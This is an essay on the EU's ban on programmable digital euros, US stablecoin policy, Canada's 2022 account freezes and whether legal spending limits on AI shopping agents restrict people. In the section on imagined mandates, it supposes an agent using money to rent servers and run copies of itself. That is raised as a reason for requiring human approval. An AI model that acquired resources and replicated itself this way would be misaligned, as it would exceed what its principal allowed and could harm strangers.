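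A ban on programmable money removes one reason to watch purchases, but the payment records remain. Under the 2023 proposal, the central banks should not be able to identify the person behind an online payment, but the user's own payment company can. Martin Schirdewan, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, told Pitz that small online payments should have privacy close to that of cash, and members from across the political spectrum have proposed similar changes. Offline payments would be more private because the money would move directly between two devices, but PPC Land explains that someone who loses the device loses the money on it. Euronews reports that an ECB official dismissed fears about privacy, but whether that confidence is justified depends on the privacy rules, not Article 24.

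Powers also tend to expand beyond their original purpose. Even without programmable money, the digital euro would need software to enforce a limit on how much each person can hold, and payment companies would have to block people on the EU's sanctions list. The ECB could also set up a system that assesses the fraud risk of each online payment before it settles. A future government that wanted to block other payments would already have much of the technology it needed.

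Canada's experience supports this objection but also provides the best reply to it. In February 2022 the government used emergency powers against a protest by truck drivers, and banks froze roughly 280 accounts without court orders. Banks could already freeze accounts to deal with ordinary crime and sanctions, and the government put that ability to a new use. But Canada had no CBDC, so refusing to create one would not have protected the protesters. A federal court did side with them, ruling that the use of those powers had been unreasonable, but the ruling came too late, in 2024. The EU's ban blocks one extension of the ECB's powers and does little about the others. Narrow legal powers and quick access to a court would probably protect people better.

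Finally, money that can expire is no use as savings. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 200 digital yuan each to 50,000 lottery winners, who had about a week to spend the money. They spent about 8.8 million of the 10 million yuan. The deadline seems fair, because the money was a gift meant for a trial and recipients might otherwise have left it untouched. The same deadline on a month's wages would force people to buy things they didn't want or lose what they had earned.

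The ban in the Council's text covers expiry dates, so it answers this objection too. The digital euro would still be a poor way to save, by design, because it would pay no interest and the ECB could limit holdings to stop people from moving large sums out of banks. If the limit were 3,000 euros, someone who held 2,900 and received another 300 would have the extra 200 moved automatically to a linked bank account. They would lose no money, but they would have to keep most of their savings in a bank.

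### What the ban leaves open

Article 24 is part of an ordinary EU law, so a later majority of governments and members of Parliament could delete it. That is harder than changing one country's law, and it would happen in public. Still, the ban lasts only as long as lawmakers keep it, so people who distrust them have little reason to be reassured. A system with no technical means of attaching rules to money would be somewhat safer, though its operators could change the software too.

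The ban also applies only to the digital euro. Banks could offer restricted accounts, companies could issue stablecoins that work only in certain shops, and governments could keep using payment cards with spending restrictions. Most German states, for example, give asylum seekers a card that works without programmable money and normally limits cash withdrawals to 50 euros a month.

This gap is partly deliberate. If the law prohibited every restricted form of payment, it would also prohibit gift cards, children's accounts and spending limits for AI agents. The EU has made sure that the money everybody must accept stays unrestricted. That seems the right priority, because people can't refuse the currency as easily as they can usually refuse a gift card. The approach gives less protection to people who depend on a benefit and have to take it in whatever form it comes.

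### The American route

The United States has rejected CBDCs. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology*, an executive order that prohibits federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting them. The order cites threats to financial stability, individual privacy and national sovereignty. The Federal Reserve had already said in 2022 that it would not issue a CBDC without clear support from the president and Congress.

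A later president could revoke the order, so opponents of a CBDC want a law. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act by 219 votes to 210. The bill exempts a digital dollar that is open to all and as private as cash. House leaders promised to attach the ban to that year's defence bill, but the final version in December left it out. In March 2026 the Senate passed a housing bill with a weaker ban that would last only until the end of 2030.

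The US Congress has encouraged private digital dollars. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, lets approved companies issue stablecoins backed by safe assets. It takes effect no later than January 2027. Issuers must have the technical ability to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy their coins, or to block their transfer. An order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision, and the people affected must be able to seek a review or appeal under existing law.

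Issuers were freezing coins well before this. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, and Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin USDC at the listed addresses. More than two years later, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning part of the service's software. The compliance company AMLBot estimates that from 2023 to 2025 Circle froze about $109 million and Tether, the largest issuer, about $3.3 billion. The wider use of Tether's coins can explain only part of this thirtyfold difference. Tether also acts faster on police requests, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. A holder's protection therefore depends partly on a private company's policy.

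| Form of money | Who can block a payment | Can the money carry purchase rules? | Who can see the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Someone who physically takes it | No | Payer and payee |
| Bank deposit | The bank, under its terms or an official order | Normally only the account can | The banks involved |
| Online digital euro, as proposed | The payment company, under the law | No, because of the ban | The payment companies; central banks without names |
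| US stablecoin | The issuer, under its terms or an official order | Yes, if its program includes them | Anyone, on a public blockchain, without names |

A government that rejects a CBDC can therefore still stop payments by ordering issuers to block them, and the issuers gain some power of their own. Public blockchains also show amounts and addresses to strangers, even though the policy began out of concern for privacy.

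Opponents of a CBDC still have reason to worry that it would make general spending rules easier to impose. A freeze order has to name particular coins or accounts, while a general rule would limit what everyone may buy. A government would have to impose such a rule on each private issuer separately, and some might refuse or sue. A central bank that ran the only ledger could apply it to everybody at once. Users who dislike one private issuer's policy can also switch to another, although Tether and Circle together have most of the market.

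Constitutional rights limit what a central bank may do to citizens, while a private issuer can write broad powers into its terms of service. An issuer that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator might also block a customer after an informal request, which is difficult to challenge in court because there is no order to appeal. The American approach lowers the risk of one rule for everyone but does less to protect individuals from unfair treatment. The European ban has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, but would leave the public with an official form of digital money.

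### An agent with a digital euro account

The EU's restriction applies to the money itself, which leaves plenty of room for limits on AI agents. For example, a principal might want an agent to spend up to 200 euros a week on groceries. The bill covers payments that someone else starts on the payer's behalf, and EU payment law already lets a customer and a payment company agree on spending limits. The principal could therefore open a separate digital euro account for the agent and have the payment company refuse anything above the limit.

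The cap is a setting on the account, whereas software sends the conditional payment when an order meets the agreed conditions, for example when the groceries arrive. Both are permitted, because the grocer receives ordinary digital euros and the principal can change the conditions for future purchases. A rule built into the 200 euros themselves would be forbidden, even though it would block exactly the same purchases.

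The ban is a disadvantage for the principal when one agent hires another, because digital euros, unlike Singapore's wrapped tokens, could not stay restricted after the second agent received them. The principal would need a second account with its own cap, or would have to reserve the money for a particular seller.

Keeping a small balance in a digital euro account would not reliably limit an agent's spending, just as it would not with a stablecoin wallet that refills itself. The bill lets users link the account to a bank account, so that a payment larger than the balance still goes through. The principal should leave the agent's account unlinked or cap its payments.

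The Council's text creates another obstacle for companies that sell shopping agents. A firm licensed only to start payments from customers' accounts would have no right to access digital euro accounts for that purpose, and would need a contract with a company that distributes the digital euro. That gives banks some control over which agents can pay, which may improve security but could also let banks keep out competitors.

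The Council's phrase "as object or effect" could also cause trouble if read literally. An account that works only at grocery shops has the effect of making its euros good only for groceries, whoever chose the rule. Stopping people from limiting their own software would be a strange way to protect their freedom to spend. The law would be clearer if the test were whether the owner of the money can lift the restriction. That test would allow the principal's grocery cap but not a benefit account that only the government could unlock.

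## Whether limits on agents' purchases are limits on people

Whether a principal can lift a limit on an agent depends on who set it. That could be the principal, the company that provides the agent, the payment firm or the state.

### Four authors of a limit

| Who sets the limit | Example | What the principal can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | A weekly cap on groceries | Change it |
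| The company that provides the agent | ChatGPT Wallet's approval step for every purchase | Use another company's agent |
| The payment firm | A bank that refuses transfers started by outside agents | Move the money to another bank |
| The state | A legal cap on what any agent may spend | Buy by hand, sue or vote |

Only a cap set by the principal is plainly an exercise of the principal's freedom, because the principal is deciding how to use their own money and can reverse the decision. The cap is still the principal's own if another company supplies the tool for setting it. For example, Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that Walmart planned to launch "Agent Profiles" in November 2026, which would let customers set a spending cap or require approval before an agent buys anything.

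When the company behind the agent sets the limit, the user has at least agreed to its terms. But someone who wants ChatGPT Wallet to buy groceries unattended can't have it do so, even if they are willing to take the risk. Their freedom to do this depends on whether another company offers a suitable agent.

Payment firms can be harder to avoid. According to Cross, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let outside AI agents read customers' account information but not move their money. These firms have good reasons to worry about fraud. A customer who disagrees can move to another bank, but that gets harder as more large banks adopt the same rule.

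Leaving a state is harder than leaving a bank. A state can also order companies to refuse certain payments. The company's software then blocks the payment, and the limit may appear in the company's terms of service, but the company can't lift it. To find out who imposed a limit, it is better to ask who could remove it than who refuses the payment.

### Whose purchase it is

The argument that a mandated limit controls people starts from contract law. The main U.S. law on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under *Section 14*, the Massachusetts Legislature's version of the act's central rule, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

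The Act's drafters regarded such software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. If a company's computer automatically orders parts when stock runs low, the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it.

They were thinking of programs that only follow fixed instructions. They also foresaw programs that would learn and change their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the law if that happened. A court could therefore still treat an AI agent differently, though the early signs point the other way. Cross mentions a tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot had acted independently. (That case was about what the chatbot told a customer, not about a purchase.)

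Attribution doesn't settle who bears every loss. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. It has no matching rule for people whose own agent makes the mistake.

If an agent's order for wine is legally its principal's order, then a law that forbids agents to order wine forbids people to order wine through agents. The agent loses nothing, since it doesn't want the wine, but the principal has to go without it or get it some other way.

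This seems right, but it doesn't show that the limit is a heavy one. A law against paying for a house in cash also rules out one way to buy it, and few people would say that it takes away their freedom to buy a house. So a mandated limit on agents does limit people, and the dispute should be about how much.

### When limiting money limits what it pays for

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) is the best-known legal authority for the idea that a limit on spending can limit a freedom. Congress had capped a person's independent spending for or against a federal candidate at $1,000 a year, and donations to a candidate at $1,000 per election. The court struck down the spending cap and upheld the donation cap.

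The court reasoned that almost every way of reaching the public costs money, so a limit on spending reduces how many issues people can discuss, how deeply they can discuss them, and how many others they can reach. A full-page advertisement in one city newspaper cost $6,971.04, almost seven times the annual cap. The court compared the cap to telling drivers they may go as far as they like on one tank of petrol.

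In its view, donation caps did less harm because a donor who has reached the cap can still speak, volunteer or buy advertisements independently. The caps also affected little of the money, since only about 5% of what candidates for Congress raised in 1974 came in amounts above $1,000.

Supporters of the spending cap had argued that Congress could limit spending just as a town could limit the noise from sound trucks, the vans with loudspeakers that campaigners drove around. The court replied that a noise limit restricts only how people use a truck, while the cap restricted how much they could use nearly every means of communication.

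Today, a limit on AI agents is closer to the noise limit than to the cap that the court struck down, because someone whose agent can't place a political advertisement can still place it themselves on the same website. If agents become almost the only practical way to buy things, the same limit will work much more like the cap, even if its wording stays the same.

The court also considered why Congress wanted the limit. It had earlier upheld a ban on burning draft cards because the government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of what people meant by burning them. By contrast, Congress had capped election spending partly to reduce the communication that the money paid for. This distinction suggests asking whether a state that limits agents objects to the agents themselves or to what people use them to buy.

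*Buckley* protects political speech but does not establish a general right to buy things. An American campaigner whose agent buys advertisements could rely on it fairly directly, but someone whose agent buys running shoes could not.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In February 2022, during Canadian truck drivers' protests over COVID-19 measures, banks froze accounts under an emergency order. The order required them to stop serving every "designated person", meaning anyone directly or indirectly involved in activities that the government had just banned. These included going to a gathering that could reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace, and giving property, possibly including food or water, to people there.

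The order was in force from 15 to 23 February. In the Parliament of Canada's *Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency* (2022), Isabelle Jacques of the finance department testified that the roughly 280 frozen products included bank accounts, credit cards and lines of credit, and were worth about 8 million Canadian dollars. Financial companies had released all of them by 24 February. Jacques said the government aimed to cut off money for illegal activities and to dissuade people from taking part.

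Jacques also said that the government had not frozen any accounts, because each bank made its own decision. The Federal Court of Appeal found that the order had "effectively deputized" the banks. The police gave them some names, but otherwise told them to "leverage the news" and use public information such as social media. People whom a bank wrongly identified had no procedure for challenging the decision. The order did not exempt joint accounts, so a freeze could also affect a spouse who had stayed at home.

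Canadian judges have disagreed about whether freezing accounts under the Emergencies Act violated a constitutional right. Justice Rouleau, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the freezes were not seizures and so did not infringe the right against unreasonable search and seizure, according to the money blog Moneyness (2024). JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024) reports that the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion a year later.

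In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the protesters' victory but not that part of the reasoning. According to the court's summary of its ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the account freezes themselves were not seizures, because the right against unreasonable search and seizure protects privacy rather than property. The court did find that making banks give customers' financial information to the police without a warrant was an unreasonable search. It also confirmed that the government had no authority to use its emergency powers and that the ban on gatherings violated freedom of expression.

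The protesters therefore won without establishing any right to use their own bank accounts. The court did not decide whether the freezes denied people due process, because the parties who raised that question were not entitled to do so.

The law is still unsettled. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case. The government complains that the lower-court judges were second-guessing it "with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments up to May 2027, more than five years after the nine-day order.

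Unlike the freeze, which stopped people from using their accounts at all, a cap on agents would still let people pay by hand. But to enforce a cap, payment firms would have to know which payments come from agents and, if the cap is per person, whose agents they are. A government with access to that information could order the firms to block the agents of particular people, such as everyone who had donated to a protest. That would be a nuisance for someone who can easily pay by hand and much worse for someone who can't.

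### The market access rule

Supporters of mandated limits can reply that states often regulate a tool without restricting the act it is used for. A speed limit restricts how fast people drive but not where they may go. For software that spends money, the best example is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010.

The SEC's rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look like mistakes, before they reach the market. The controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off. The thresholds apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself, as the SEC explained in its later order against the broker Knight Capital. If a customer has already used 4.8 million dollars of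 a 5 million dollar threshold, the controls should reject an order for another 400,000.

Knight showed what can happen without working controls. According to the SEC (2013), the company had left an unused, defective function in its order-routing software since 2005, and a faulty update in July 2012 let some orders trigger it. When the market opened on 1 August, the software could no longer recognise that it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

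The rule was already in force that day. Knight's financial controls could not stop orders that took the whole firm over its thresholds. Knight had also not connected the account that received the trades to the controls on its total exposure, and it had no adequate check on orders just before they left for the market, such as a comparison with the orders that had come in. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

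A legal duty to set limits also doesn't guarantee useful ones. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million after the SEC found that it had set some of its limits far too high. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares. Such cases can't show how much harm the rule has prevented, because blocked orders cause no losses to investigate.

The rule supports some mandated limits on AI agents better than others. The SEC requires brokers to set a threshold but lets them choose the number, and it doesn't use the rule to discourage people from owning particular shares. The rule also protects people other than the trader, because a runaway program can disrupt a shared market and leave its broker to cover the losses.

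The SEC's original proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies the rule's controls to all trading through a broker's access, including orders the broker handles for customers in the traditional way, and doesn't single out software. A law that restricted a purchase only when an AI agent made it would go further than this precedent.

### What governments and companies have proposed

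Denton suggested that authorities could cap agents' wallets or restrict their purposes, which would be a limit of this kind. But this was a suggestion on a central bank's staff blog, not a law, and Denton was mainly concerned with dangerous agents rather than with shopping.

Other recent measures deal with supervision and liability. Cross reports that on 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued final guidelines on AI risk, which take effect a year later. Banks that run payment agents will have to list them in an inventory, assess their risks and show that the board oversees them. In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make developers and operators liable under computer-crime law when their agents cause damage by hacking, a different problem from overspending.

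The payments processor FIS wants agents to have their own virtual cards with spending limits, approved sellers and automatic expiry. These limits would be part of a product on the market, which customers could compare with what other companies offer.

Wagman objects to approval of every purchase and would probably oppose a law that required it. If the rules specified in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes, as Wagman proposes, companies could price and insure the risk. An insurer might then charge less for an agent with a low cap, and a principal could pay more for a higher one. This would discourage reckless spending without forbidding it, but would do little about harm too large for any company to pay for.

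### Three imagined mandates

Suppose a law lets AI agents spend at most 200 dollars a day per principal unless a person approves more. Most people would rarely notice, since the average buyer in the x402 payment figures spent about 38 dollars in a month. A family booking a holiday would have to approve a few large payments, which they would probably want to do anyway.

The cap would be much more of a burden for a small shop whose agent places 80 orders a day at 50 dollars each. The agent could place four of them without approval, and somebody would spend an hour and a quarter approving the other 76 at one minute each. The owner could approve them all at once, but would soon stop reading the list.

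The cap mainly protects the principal, who could already have set one, so this protection is a weak reason for the state to overrule them. A law modelled on the market access rule would require every agent's account to have a cap but let the principal choose the amount. Some people would set it far too high, as Merrill Lynch did, but they would mostly be risking their own money.

A law could also forbid agents to buy computing power without human approval. The safety argument is that an agent with money could otherwise pay to run copies of itself, which might harm strangers. The state would object only to software renting servers unattended, not to people renting them. Of the three mandates, this one seems the easiest to justify.

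Requiring a person's approval could still cause problems. Many online shops use software that automatically rents more servers when visitors arrive, and if it needs approval at three in the morning, the site may be down until the owner wakes up. Such software is much older than today's AI agents, so the law would have to say which programs it covers. It should also let people approve purchases in advance, for example up to 20 extra servers for six hours. The Canadian appeal court asked whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough, and pointed out that Ontario and Nova Scotia had banned blocking roads rather than attending protests. Advance approval would likewise be less restrictive, and it would still stop an agent from expanding without limit.

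Finally, suppose the law forbids agents from buying lawful goods that the government dislikes, such as cigarettes, sugary drinks or certain books. Most people could still buy them themselves in a few minutes. If inconvenience were all that mattered, this might be the mildest of the three mandates.

A ban on agents buying particular goods is the hardest limit to defend, because the government objects to the goods themselves, and a cigarette does the same damage whoever orders it. If the government has a good case against cigarettes, it can tax or ban them openly and answer to voters. Banning only agents from buying them would let it discourage the purchase while claiming that everyone was still free to make it.

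There is reason to think that restricting agents' purchases would change what people buy, even if people could still buy the restricted items themselves. When SNAP stopped covering certain drinks, recipients' total purchases of them fell by about 12%, although most could have bought them with their own money. The comparison isn't exact, because a rule on agents wouldn't take away a subsidy. Somebody would also have to check the items in each basket to enforce the rule. If the rule restricted books, an American court would probably apply reasoning like that in *Buckley* and object to the government's purpose.

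Some rules about particular goods do have a reason that concerns the agent. An agent might order whisky for a 15-year-old who uses a parent's account, and no shop assistant is there to ask for identification. But an age check on delivery would solve that problem and let adults' agents keep buying whisky.

### When buying by hand is hard

These judgements assume that people can easily buy things themselves. For a blind person whose screen reader doesn't work on a shop's website, or someone who can't use a keyboard, an agent may be the first practical way to shop online without help. If agents can't buy cigarettes, that person has to ask a relative or carer, who then knows about the purchase and may refuse to make it. A rule that delays most people by a few minutes could therefore deprive a disabled person of their privacy and some of their independence.

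Human approval is less of a barrier if people can give it in a way that suits them. A law that accepted a spoken confirmation or a standing instruction would exclude fewer people than one that required a fingerprint or face scan. An exemption for disabled people could also help, but they might have to prove their disability to a bank or an AI company to get it, so it would be better to make the approval step accessible to everyone.

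The effect of the three mandates would also depend on income. None of them would apply to a human assistant, who could buy wine, books and server time on an employer's behalf. People who can afford only software would therefore lose some of the freedom to delegate that people who can afford an assistant would keep.

The burden also grows as people delegate more. Suppose buying something by hand takes ten minutes longer than leaving it to an agent. If a mandate makes a household buy three things a month by hand, the household loses half an hour. If the mandate affects 30 purchases, the household loses five hours, enough to make some people give up on things they would have bought.

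The ten minutes could grow too. If nearly all customers send agents, sellers will have less reason to maintain websites that people can use, and may charge more for orders by hand. People could then lose the freedom to buy for themselves without any change in the law. A mandate should therefore expire after a few years unless lawmakers renew it. Before they do, they should find out how many people still buy by hand and how long it takes them. They could also require large sellers to keep a checkout that people can use, much as some governments require shops to accept cash.
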